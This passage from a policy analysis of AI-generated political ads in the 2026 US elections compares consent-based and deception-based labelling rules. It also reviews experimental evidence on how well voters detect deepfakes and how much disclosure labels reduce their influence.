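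The intent column has no disputes because it uses a loose test. All four sponsors wanted a candidate to lose, but so does the sponsor of every attack ad, so the test does little to distinguish between them. A narrower test would require intent to deceive. The NRSC could then point to its label and to its narrator, who calls the performance a "dramatic reading", and Blakeman could point to the jokes. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told Newsday that AI-generated ads are meant to provoke an emotional reaction, not to fool voters. If he is right, the narrower test would exclude most sponsors, including some whose ads do mislead people.

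There is no real dispute about the consent column either. Flanagan's campaign had used the original photo, but that does not mean she agreed to a version with a pile of cash. The AI-use trigger would also cover all four ads if North Star Dawn used AI. The two triggers give different results when an ad shows only people who consented, or no real people.

### Hard cases for a consent rule

**An obvious cartoon or parody.** In June, Blakeman posted a video of a muscular version of himself stealing a basketball from Hochul and Mamdani, then leaping over the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, to dunk it. Nobody would mistake it for real footage, but the rule would require a label because three of the four people in it presumably did not agree to appear. The video's maker, Walter Shub, a software engineer and campaign volunteer, said in *Blakeman and Trump's anti-Hochul AI images are no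 slam dunk* (Campbell, 2026) that he abhorred deepfakes meant to trick people, and compared his own work to old political cartoons. The rule would not make that distinction because it is triggered by a lack of consent, whereas a rule triggered by deception would.

In some cartoons, it is also hard to tell whether a real person is shown. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* describes an ad supporting Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky that featured an elephant with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap. To apply a rule about "the person shown", someone would have to decide whether the elephant depicts Trump.

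A parody can still contain a serious accusation. Charles McCall, another candidate for governor of Oklahoma, ran an ad in which he chopped a banana in half while threatening people who promote sex changes for children. Make Oklahoma Great Again responded with deepfakes of McCall as "Banana Chuck," with a banana in his pocket, and accused him of secretly supporting such procedures. Viewers would learn from a label that the depiction was fake, but not whether the accusation was true.

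Another of Blakeman's videos imitated the cartoon *South Park*, with AI-generated voices that sounded like Hochul's and Mamdani's. The drawn figures could not fool anyone, but the election lawyer Sarah Steiner said in City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026) that an average viewer could reasonably take the speech for real audio set to animation. The rule would cover this video because the cartoon depicts both politicians. Read literally, it would exempt a radio ad with the same soundtrack, because nobody would be "shown". Olson's own example of a true deepfake was a radio ad that used Flanagan's voice for words she never said. The rule should therefore say "shown or heard" to cover such ads.

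During a government shutdown, the NRSC made a 30-second ad in which a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, says "Every day gets better for us." Particle.news' *NRSC Posts AI-Generated Schumer Video During Shutdown Standoff* reports that Schumer had said this in a print interview with the news site Punchbowl News. The words were accurate, but the NRSC had to invent his expression and tone, and it paired the clip with footage of service members at a food bank. The consent trigger applies here regardless of the quotation's accuracy. A label would be a small burden for an honest sponsor, since viewers would also learn from a notice reading "AI re-enactment of a real quote" that the quote is genuine.

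**An actor or lookalike.** The rule would not apply if a campaign filmed a human actor made up as its opponent, however convincing the actor was, because the ad would not use AI. The case is harder if the campaign uses AI to make a lookalike's face more like the politician's. The sponsor could argue that the ad shows the lookalike, who signed a release. To close that loophole, the rule would have to require consent from the person the ad imitates.

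**A dead person.** The dead cannot consent, so the literal rule would require a label on every ad with a synthetic Abraham Lincoln. That label would be harmless but unnecessary. A label would be more useful on a deepfake of a recently deceased senator endorsing a candidate. Legislators could let heirs consent, but then a family could approve, or sell, an unlabelled endorsement that the senator never gave. Requiring the label in every case would be simpler.

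In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo ran an ad with AI-generated scenes of himself as a subway conductor, a stockbroker and a window washer. Gizmodo's *Mamdani Ridicules Andrew Cuomo's New AI-Generated Campaign Ad* quotes the script, in which he admits that he could only pretend to do such jobs. The consent trigger sensibly exempts this ad, which is a harmless, flattering video of the candidate himself.

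The same exemption would cover a more deceptive ad. Jasmine Crockett, who ran against Talarico in the Texas primary, used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads. Her campaign would not tell reporters directly whether the image was synthetic. The Washington Examiner reported that critics found ads like this more misleading than outlandish ones, and they have a point, because the size of a crowd is evidence of a candidate's support. But Crockett was presumably content with her own ad, and the people added to the crowd aren't real, so they can't object.

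A super PAC that runs an ad favouring a candidate might appear to be coordinating illegally if it asked the candidate to sign a release. Cautious groups would probably label such ads instead, even if the candidate liked them.

A realistic fake video of a riot with no identifiable person in it could badly mislead voters about crime, but the consent trigger would not apply because the video shows nobody whose consent would be needed. Many deception triggers would not cover it either. Minnesota's law, for example, refers to the speech or conduct of "an individual", so a rule meant to cover the riot video would have to mention events as well.

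Several sponsors have already used invented people. In one of Blakeman's videos, an invented drug dealer, undocumented immigrant and energy executive declare their support for Hochul. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a Citizens for Sanity ad in which two women discuss a new language called "Talarico". The rule would not require a label on an ad that shows only invented people.

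In 2025, Cuomo's campaign posted and quickly deleted an ad in which invented criminals explained why they supported Mamdani, according to TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With 'Racist' Imagery*. The rule would reach that ad only because Mamdani also appears in it. A sponsor could avoid the label by cutting Mamdani and keeping the criminals, the most inflammatory part of the ad.

Some ads without real people deserve the exemption. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reported that Blakeman's campaign made an ad about a Tooth Fairy who can no longer afford to leave money for children. A rule triggered by AI use would require a label on that ad, though viewers would be no better informed.

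### The case for consent and the case against

The main argument for a consent trigger is that a signed release settles whether the rule applies. Nobody has to decide whether the NRSC's ad was fair to Talarico, whether Blakeman was joking, or what North Star Dawn intended. A station can check for the release before an ad runs, whereas courts may act too late in a campaign, as Olson observed of the Flanagan dispute.

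The consent requirement also protects people who are not running for office. A super PAC's ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, showed a synthetic scene of him at a board game with the podcaster Hasan Piker and El-Sayed's half-sister, Eman Abdelhadi. The game included a card reading "Death to America". Etzioni's rule would protect Piker and Abdelhadi because it covers any person shown, not only candidates.

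The main argument against the rule is that opponents almost never consent to appear in attack ads, so it would in effect require a label on every synthetic image of an opponent. Blakeman's dunk would need the same label as a realistic series of ads that showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments and did not disclose the use of AI. Viewers who see the label on obvious jokes may stop treating it as a warning. Peter Loge, who directs a project on ethics in political communication at George Washington University, told City & State that the means of deception matters less than the deception itself. By that standard, the rule should target deception rather than the use of AI.

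An exemption for satire would reduce the number of pointless labels, but someone would have to judge which ads are satire, and a consent trigger is meant to avoid that kind of judgement. Blakeman's campaign has claimed New York's satire exemption for several videos, including the one with the cloned voices. Steiner replied that a campaign cannot simply describe controversial material as parody.

If the rule has no exemption, requiring a label places a fairly small burden on a joke that viewers already understand. Keeping the ad off the air is a much larger burden, especially if the ad's target can insist on it. The consent trigger is therefore much easier to defend if the sponsor can always run the ad with a label instead.

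Legislators could cover the ads the rule misses by also requiring a label on any ad that would mislead a reasonable viewer about a person or an event. This would reach Crockett's crowd and the fabricated riot. Someone would again have to judge what is misleading, but only for ads that the consent test did not already cover. Minnesota's law instead requires realism, lack of consent and intent together, so it reaches fewer ads than any one of those tests would.

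### What "plain-language" would require

The Talarico ad is labeled "AI GENERATED", which most people understand, and the label is on screen for almost the whole ad. Dale describes small text in the bottom right-hand corner for about three seconds near the start, then smaller and fainter text for more than a minute while the synthetic Talarico speaks, then the larger version again for the last five seconds. The label is therefore hardest to see during the part of the ad where viewers most need it. Farid did not notice it when he first watched the video, and The American Prospect thought many voters might miss it too.

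This label would satisfy a rule that required only plain words and a minimum duration. To change the label, the rule would have to set a minimum text size, perhaps as a share of the screen's height, and a minimum contrast with the background. It would also have to require the full-size text whenever the synthetic person is visible.

Viewers also cannot tell from the label "AI GENERATED" whether AI made the background, the voice or the whole man, or that Talarico wrote the posts but not the remarks between them. A more useful label would read: "James Talarico did not record this video. The posts are his. AI made the rest." Those 15 words would fit easily into his 85-second ad, but a label that long would be harder to take in during the 15-second Mazzei ad, where "This meeting never happened" might work better.

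Other sponsors' labels show what a drafter would need to rule out:

- The El-Sayed ad has both a written and a spoken notice, so it reaches people who are listening without watching. But the notice says the ad was "created in whole or in part" with AI, which does not tell viewers which scenes are fake.
- A Paxton ad showed his primary opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with Crockett. It carried a clear statement that some of its video was satire and did not represent real events, but only in small text at the end.
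- Blakeman's campaign added "Made with AI" to its post of the *South Park* video after City & State asked about it, but not to the video itself. Anyone who downloads the video and posts it elsewhere leaves the label behind.
- In an ad from Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, a synthetic version of her opponent, Josh Shapiro, announces that the ad was created with AI. The disclosure is audible, but it is part of the joke, and it comes from the person whose words viewers are supposed to distrust.

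Ads that mix real and synthetic footage need careful labelling. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted fake images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, among genuine ones. A label on the whole set would have cast doubt on the real pictures, and a brief label at the end would not have identified the fakes. Labelling each synthetic scene while it is on screen solves both problems, but in a fast-cut ad the label would disappear too quickly to read. In such ads, a drafter could require the sponsor to keep each synthetic scene on screen long enough for viewers to read its label.

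## Can voters tell the fakes from real footage?

People who know they are taking a test catch about half of the latest AI-generated videos of someone speaking. They call real footage fake much less often, so they do better than guessing, except with videos from the most convincing generator. Voters at home aren't warned to look for fakes, so they probably catch fewer.

According to the headline of Etzioni's column, most voters can't spot the fakes. That could mean that a typical voter misses most deepfakes, or that she can't tell fake from real at all. A viewer who catches 40 fakes in 100 and never doubts a genuine clip fits the first description but not the second.

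### What voters say about themselves

In a September 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, more than half of Americans said they were not confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to CNS Maryland, a news service at the University of Maryland. That term covers text and photographs as well as video, so the answers are not specifically about political ads.

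Confidence is also a poor guide to ability. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants judged whether videos were real and rated their confidence. Their average confidence was almost identical for real videos and deepfakes (3.57 and 3.56), although they judged the real ones correctly more often. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that most people overestimate their ability because they remember the fakes they caught and never notice the ones they missed. If so, some of the Americans who told Pew they were confident overestimated their ability.

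A poll by Scripps News and the polling firm Talker Research asked voters about their experience instead. Rafferty (2026) reported in *Scripps News poll* on 14 October that 40 per cent of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. The Kansas City station KSHB's copy of the story, updated about an hour later, gave 43 per cent in its headline. Both figures are below half, which seems to count against Etzioni's claim.

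The result depends partly on what people count as being fooled, since a voter who briefly wondered whether an ad was real might answer yes or no. It also depends on whether people know the terms. In 2023, nearly six in ten Americans were not sure what a deepfake was, according to a Pew survey cited by Gerbo (2026) in a video report for The Washington Times.

A more basic problem is that voters can report being fooled by an ad only if they later found out it was fake. Suppose an ad fools 80 of 100 voters, and half of them later learn from the news that it was fake. If everyone answers honestly, 40 per cent will say it fooled them. The poll would give the same result if the ad fooled only 40 voters and all of them found out. A deepfake that nobody exposed would not show up in the poll.

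The 43 per cent is therefore probably too low, though it could be too high. Some voters may have wrongly remembered a genuine ad as AI-generated, or claimed to have been fooled by an ad that only annoyed them.

### How people score when tested

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which clips are fake. Most use equal numbers of real and fake clips and ask for a verdict on each. Someone who flips a coin will get about half of each kind right, while someone who answers "real" every time will get every real clip right and every fake wrong. Both will score about 50 per cent, so an overall score near that level means the viewer's answers contain no information about which clips are fake.

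A viewer who flags 50 per cent of the fakes may or may not be guessing, because that score depends on how readily the viewer calls clips fake. A researcher therefore has to compare it with the share of real clips that the viewer wrongly flags. Someone who is guessing flags real and fake clips at the same rate, so the gap between the two rates measures how well the viewer tells them apart.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the 2026 experiment closest to a political deepfake. The researchers collected 271 real clips, each showing one person addressing a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and used seven recent video generators to make matching fakes. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound and could replay each one up to ten times. Each session had 30 clips, half of them fake. Ten clips came from the new collection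 and twenty from two older ones. The researchers did not record who took part, but they estimated from the timing that about 118 people completed the 232 sessions.

The volunteers caught 52.6 per cent of the new fakes and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the real clips, a gap of almost 29 points that guessing would not produce. Their overall accuracy was about 64 per cent. (The counts for individual generators give a slightly lower detection rate for fakes, 588 of 1,151, or 51 per cent.) Shykula and colleagues describe the detection rate as near chance, and their title, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the result.

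The same volunteers caught 74.5 per cent of the fakes in one of the older collections and 69.8 per cent in the other. Those fakes mostly alter a face or its movements, whereas the new generators produce the whole scene. The volunteers did about equally well on the real clips from all three collections, so they scored lower on the new fakes because those fakes are more convincing, not because they were watching less carefully.

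Scores also varied greatly between generators. The volunteers caught about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but fewer than half of those from Google's Veo 3.1. They did worst on clips from LTX 2.3, an openly available model from Lightricks, when it started from the first frame of a real video. They flagged 25.2 per cent of these, about the same rate as for real footage, so they apparently saw no difference. That figure is based on 107 answers and could easily be eight points too high or too low.

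The LTX result is the most worrying for elections, because a campaign that wants to imitate an opponent can also start from a real picture. But starting from a real picture does not always produce better fakes. With HunyuanVideo 1.5, another open model, the volunteers caught slightly more of the clips that started from a real frame than of those that started from a written description.

An experiment with a broader group of viewers found a smaller overall gap. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, recruited 87 people aged 18 to 70 with no professional experience of AI or video production. Each judged 36 silent clips of eight to twelve seconds, half of them AI-generated. The clips showed natural scenery, historical footage or film scenes. Five designers made several versions of each fake and kept the best, as an ad agency would.

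Participants were right 60 per cent of the time overall. They flagged as AI-generated only 43 per cent of the clips Veo 3 had made from written descriptions and 36 per cent of the real clips, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The figures imply that participants answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time, although Sarfraz and colleagues describe a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic. Participants were suspicious mainly of scenery, where they wrongly flagged about 52 per cent of the real clips.

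The table compares these results with those of *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*. The gaps, and the overall figure for fakes in *Synthetic Realities*, are calculated from the published percentages.

| Experiment | Fakes | Fakes caught | Real clips wrongly flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | All seven generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 28.6 points |
| | Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 24.0% | 52.5 points |
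| | Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 24.0% | 23.5 points |
| | LTX 2.3, from a real frame | 25.2% | 24.0% | 1.2 points |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | All three methods | 57% | 36% | 21 points |
| | Veo 3, from a description | 43% | 36% | 7 points |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Existing deepfakes | 72% | 21% | 51 points |

The viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* did best, and some of their clips showed politicians. But several of the deepfakes were old and well known, so the result is better evidence about the fakes of a few years ago than about those of 2026. Each participant also judged only two real videos and two deepfakes on average.

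*SynthForensics* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people watched pairs of videos and said which could be fake, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers. When one video was real and the other synthetic, they flagged the synthetic one only 40.2 per cent of the time.

Earlier studies also reported poor detection. Shykula and colleagues cite Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, which put human accuracy near chance. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake photographs of faces, and in many of them untrained participants also scored close to chance. But accuracy depends heavily on which fakes the researchers choose, so an average across studies is a poor guide to any particular ad. Photographs also lack the movement that viewers can judge in a video.

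Political ads have sound, but both experiments with recent video generators left it out. Sound could help viewers spot a fake, since the voice may not match the lips, though voice cloning has become very good. Sarfraz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time. A cloned voice may therefore reassure a voter who doubts the picture.

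These experiments measure average performance, so they don't show what proportion of voters can spot fakes. An average of 50 per cent could mean that everyone catches half the fakes, or that half the people catch all of them and the rest catch none. A session in the DF26 experiment included only five of the new fakes, too few to distinguish skilled participants from lucky ones.

### From the test to the campaign

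The experiments differed from ordinary television viewing because half of the clips were fake and the participants knew they were looking for fakes.

Suppose a voter sees 1,000 political ads over a campaign, 20 of which contain deepfakes, and judges them as well as the students judged the DF26 clips. She catches 10 or 11 of the 20 but also wrongly flags about 235 of the other 980, so roughly 96 per cent of the ads she flags are genuine. Her overall accuracy is about 76 per cent, while a voter who trusts every ad is right 98 per cent of the time and catches no fakes. When fakes are rare, overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for measuring a viewer's ability to spot them.

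Few people would reject a quarter of the genuine footage they see during a campaign. They are more likely to trust an ad unless something about it looks wrong, and *SynthForensics* cites earlier research in which people answered "real" when they were unsure. If the same voter questions only one ad in five, she will catch about two of the 20 deepfakes and wrongly flag about 47 other ads. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the example shows how a person who does reasonably well in an experiment can miss nine deepfakes in ten at home. Sarfraz and colleagues likewise warn that research may underestimate people's susceptibility because it often tests them in ideal conditions.

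However, an ad gives viewers clues that a silent five-second clip does not. It usually names a sponsor, and most viewers know that attack ads exaggerate. An Oklahoma Republican who knows Mike Mazzei's record may doubt that he ever hugged Hillary Clinton, however good the video looks. But this reasoning works only against implausible fakes, and would have been little help with the synthetic James Talarico, who was reading real posts.

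Visual clues become outdated quickly. Loreben Tuquero of PolitiFact told CNS Maryland that AI-generated videos usually last around eight seconds, and advised viewers to look closely at teeth and hands, but the synthetic Talarico had already talked for more than a minute in March. In *Synthetic Realities*, which used an earlier Lightricks model, clips that started from a still image were the easiest fakes to catch, and participants identified 79 per cent of them. A few months later, in the DF26 experiment, clips made the same way with the newer LTX 2.3 were the hardest to catch. The two experiments used different kinds of scenes, so the comparison is rough.

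### Age and familiarity

An ad used AI to show Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen and checking into a hotel. Massie said his opponents were hoping older voters would not realise it was "an AI-generated lie".

Researchers at the University of Florida who study ageing and deception told The Washington Times that older people tend to be somewhat more trusting of what they see. This tendency, which psychologists call truth bias, grows stronger when a message is repeated. They also said that AI-generated images are often smooth and polished, which makes them easy to process, and people can mistake that ease for authenticity. Older viewers may be especially trusting of an ad on a familiar television channel.

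The statistics Gerbo cites are less direct. Researchers at Princeton and New York University found that Americans aged 65 and over shared about seven times as much false information on Facebook during the 2016 campaign as those aged 18 to 29. But the study measured who shared false articles, not who could recognise fake videos, and fewer than 9 per cent of Americans shared any links to fake news sites. The Florida researchers also stressed that older people who are analytical or comfortable with technology can spot manipulated content. Age is probably a disadvantage on average, but these findings do not show how large it is for AI-generated ads.

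The DF26 volunteers were mostly students at technical universities, who may be better than the average voter at noticing such fakes. If so, their 52.6 per cent overestimates how well the electorate would do.

Familiarity with the person shown should help voters spot a fake. Someone who has watched a senator for twenty years knows how he talks and moves, and what he would never say. The DF26 results do not separate familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, and most of the fakes in that experiment showed people the viewers had no reason to know. Voters might therefore be better at spotting a deepfake of a national figure such as Chuck Schumer than the experiment suggests. Familiarity would help less in a primary for state office, where many voters may first see the candidate in an attack ad.

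### Does being fooled change votes?

The share of viewers who mistake a deepfake for real footage doesn't measure its effect on an election. A deepfake can fool a voter without changing her vote, for example if she already planned to vote against the person it shows. It can also change the vote of someone who knows it is fake. A voter who recognised the synthetic Talarico as fake, for instance, could still dislike what the real Talarico had written.

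After the midterms, NPR ran Javaid's report under a headline that AI-generated ads "didn't sway voters". Talarico's victory and the heavy Republican losses make it hard to argue that the ads were decisive, but they don't show that the ads had no effect, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them. Republican groups paid for most of the AI-generated ads in a year when voters were turning against Republicans for other reasons.

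Individual races are no more conclusive. Talarico, Mazzei and Peggy Flanagan all won after sponsors attacked them with disputed or AI-generated images, while Massie and Senator John Cornyn lost their primaries. Massie lost by ten percentage points, and his opponent did especially well among older voters, as one would expect if the hotel ad had fooled them. But the race set a record for advertising in a House contest, and the ads accused Massie of betraying Donald Trump, which could have turned older Republicans against him even without AI. The Washington Times reporter Seth McLaughlin called a direct link between the ad and the result "quite debatable".

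An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would randomly assign some voters to watch the deepfake and others to watch an ad that made the same accusation without a deepfake, then compare how the two groups intended to vote. But a shift of one percentage point could decide a close race, and researchers would need about 39,000 voters in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift that small in an evenly divided electorate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A smaller experiment could miss an effect large enough to matter.

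A change in opinion is easier to detect. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Dobber and colleagues in which a deepfake that made a politician look bad worsened people's attitudes towards him. The technology was much cruder then, so current deepfakes might have a larger effect. But a lower opinion of a politician does not always change how someone votes, especially if they would never have supported him.

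*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most of the synthetic images in that campaign came from accounts with little visibility and reached small audiences. This is only partly reassuring for the United States, because a sponsor who buys airtime can reach a large audience without followers. The Canadian researchers were more worried about a few credible fabrications at tense moments than about the total number of fakes.

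AI-generated ads could also hurt their sponsors. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that distrust of AI is one thing the American right and left share (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*). She thought Ken Paxton would probably have done better to present Talarico's quotations on their own. Viewers can only react against the use of AI if they realise an ad used it, so sponsors of the most convincing deepfakes risk the least backlash.

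Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that people who see a public figure doing something bad might still feel negatively about that person afterwards, even when they know the ad is synthetic. O'Connor's argument is about how emotions work and is not based on measurements from the 2026 campaign. If O'Connor is right, even an unconvincing image such as Flanagan's pile of cash could have left some viewers thinking of her as corrupt.

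## Does a label change what viewers believe?

A prominent label makes viewers more doubtful about a deepfake and weakens its influence on them, but seldom removes that influence entirely. For a label to prevent the harm, a viewer has to notice it, understand it, stop believing the scene, and stop holding it against the person shown. In experiments, some viewers fail at each of these steps.

### Noticing and understanding the label

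Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes an experiment by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the trade body for people who make campaign ads. The researchers made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one without AI and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some viewers saw a notice that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad, and others did not. Many viewers missed the notice when it was in small type, but in larger type it measurably reduced viewers' trust in the ad.

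The AAPC's members have an interest in showing that disclaimers cause trouble, but the finding about type size is easy to believe, since even a forensics specialist overlooked the label on the Talarico ad at first. People also miss labels when they have little else to look at. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues put a small banner under a single social media post, and some participants said they had not noticed it at first.

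*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot experiment in which 97.8 per cent of the participants who got an AI label correctly recalled it afterwards. But chatbot users can read at their own pace, unlike people watching a 15-second ad.

Viewers who notice a label may still misread it. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) reported two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them, though they did not take the label to mean "false". Altay and Gilardi attribute the lower ratings to people assuming that AI did all the work. A viewer who makes the same assumption about a political ad labeled "AI generated" might conclude that the whole ad is invented, when only a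 handshake is synthetic.

### Disbelieving the scene

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that provide the most direct evidence on deepfakes. In the first two, American participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

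Of the viewers who got this warning and then watched a deepfake, 69 per cent in the first experiment, 82 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third believed the video was fake. So between about a fifth and two-fifths of viewers did not accept a very clear warning.

Viewers who accepted that the video was fake often gave reasons other than the warning. In the third experiment, which used the most modern deepfake, only 6 of the 30 people who thought the video was fake mentioned the warning, while 24 mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw. As video generators improve, viewers will find fewer flaws that confirm a label, and more of them may believe the video instead.

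### Influence that survives the label

Clark and Lewandowsky also asked participants whether Carter was guilty, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say. The table gives the results of their second experiment, which had 275 participants. The general warning was only that deepfakes exist, and the specific warning was about the video itself. A control group saw a real video in which noise covered the incriminating words.

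| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Thought Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession covered by noise | None | −0.29 | 10% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86% |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 63% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 90% |
| Real | General | 1.49 | 82% |
| Real | Specific | 1.29 | 66% |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the real confession. The specific warning removed about 63 per cent of the deepfake's effect, measured against the control group (1.52 of 2.43 points). That is a substantial benefit, but nearly half of the warned viewers still thought Carter was guilty because of a video they had just been told was fake. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so these figures are approximate.

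The video influenced even people who believed it was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 175 participants got the warning and agreed that the video was fake. They still rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and 28 of them relied on what he had said in the video. People who got the warning were also more likely than the control group to consider him unsuitable for public office, which is closer to the judgement a voter makes.

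The design may exaggerate this effect. Carter does not exist, so some participants may have treated his confession as part of a story, as a filmgoer considers a character guilty while knowing the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out, although none of the participants' written explanations suggested this confusion. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas many voters already have an opinion of a senator.

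Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. In the video, a synthetic witness accused a fictional politician of causing a hit-and-run accident. A deepfake warning made viewers less likely to think the politician guilty, but they still suspected him more than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants also learned that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect.

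Both research teams showed the warning on its own before the video, and Spearing and colleagues kept it on screen for at least five seconds. A faint line of text in the corner of an ad would have less effect because fewer viewers would notice it. If only half of viewers noticed it (a hypothetical figure), and it removed 63 per cent of the ad's influence on them, it would remove about 31 per cent overall.

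Other studies of political deepfakes differ on how long the damage lasts. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes research in which the videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes gave participants false memories of invented political scandals and in some cases reduced voting intention by up to 20 per cent. But in a follow-up with 300 people, researchers found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after they told participants the truth. A full explanation after the video may therefore work where a label fails, but a sponsor is unlikely to provide one.

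*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion about labels, as its title indicates. If labels help a politician's critics most, they may help least with a deepfake of a popular politician endorsing something, because the people most inclined to believe it would be admirers.

### Labels on arguments

A label seems to make no difference to how persuasive a message is when AI has written an argument instead of faking an event. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

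The messages moved participants' views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95 per cent of those who got the AI label believed it, but their views changed about as much as those of people who got no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. In the chatbot experiment, support for a policy rose by 13.1 points among people who got the AI label and 12.6 points among those who did not.

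These findings are weak evidence about how labels affect belief in deepfakes. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good whether a person or a machine wrote it, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the arguments they used. But a video of Mike Mazzei hugging Hillary Clinton is evidence of a friendship only if the hug happened, so a viewer who learns that AI made the video has a reason to change her mind.

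The findings are more relevant to the ad in which a synthetic Chuck Schumer repeats a remark the real Schumer made to a reporter. Viewers who read the label on that ad should still believe he said the words, so the label has not failed if the true quotation still influences them. But it should make them disregard the smile that AI added.

### "Made with AI" or "this never happened"

A process label describes how content was made, such as "made with AI", while a falsehood label describes what is wrong with it, such as "this person did not say this". Wittenberg and colleagues compared versions of both in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

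The table shows how much each label reduced belief compared with no label, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Experiment | What the label said about the content | Reduction in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | AI generated it | 0.14 |
| First | Someone altered, manipulated or fabricated it | 0.27 |
| First | Fact-checkers had reviewed it (headed "False") | 0.23 |
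| Second | AI generated it and it could mislead people | 0.34 |
| Second | Someone edited or altered it and it could mislead people | 0.28 |

All of these effects are modest. If belief followed a bell curve, a reduction of 0.14 standard deviations would move an average viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th, and a reduction of 0.34 would move her to about the 37th. The label that mentioned only AI reduced belief less than the one that mentioned manipulation. It also reduced belief less than the "False" label, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, a warning that the image could mislead people and a statement that AI had generated it reduced belief by similar amounts on average.

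The plain AI label also had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the post. In the first experiment, the labels that did not mention AI all made people less likely to say they would share it. Sharing matters for videos like Ken Paxton's because campaigns post them for free and rely on supporters to spread them.

Wording may not solve the problem of lingering influence. Spearing and colleagues warned viewers outright that the content was "likely to be false", and viewers still relied on the video. None of these experiments tested a notice such as "this person did not say this" on a political ad, so the best evidence for such wording is indirect.

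Etzioni's phrase "plain-language label" could describe a label that reads "AI generated" or one that identifies the content as false. The second fits better if plain language is meant to give viewers the information they need. Viewers of the Mazzei ad need to know that the meeting never happened, which they would have to infer from an "AI generated" label. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that labels should indicate whether a change matters to the audience instead of only describing the technique.

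Falsehood labels are harder to write accurately. For example, "James Talarico did not say this" would mislead viewers of an ad in which a synthetic Talarico reads his real posts. A label about participation, such as "James Talarico did not record this video", avoids this problem and suits a rule based on consent.

### Side effects of labelling

**Unlabelled fakes may seem more authentic.** Once viewers get used to seeing labels on fakes, they may assume that an ad without one is real. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, earlier work showed that when only some false stories carry a fact-check warning, people find the other false stories more believable. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that AI labels could have the same effect, although their own experiments did not test for it.

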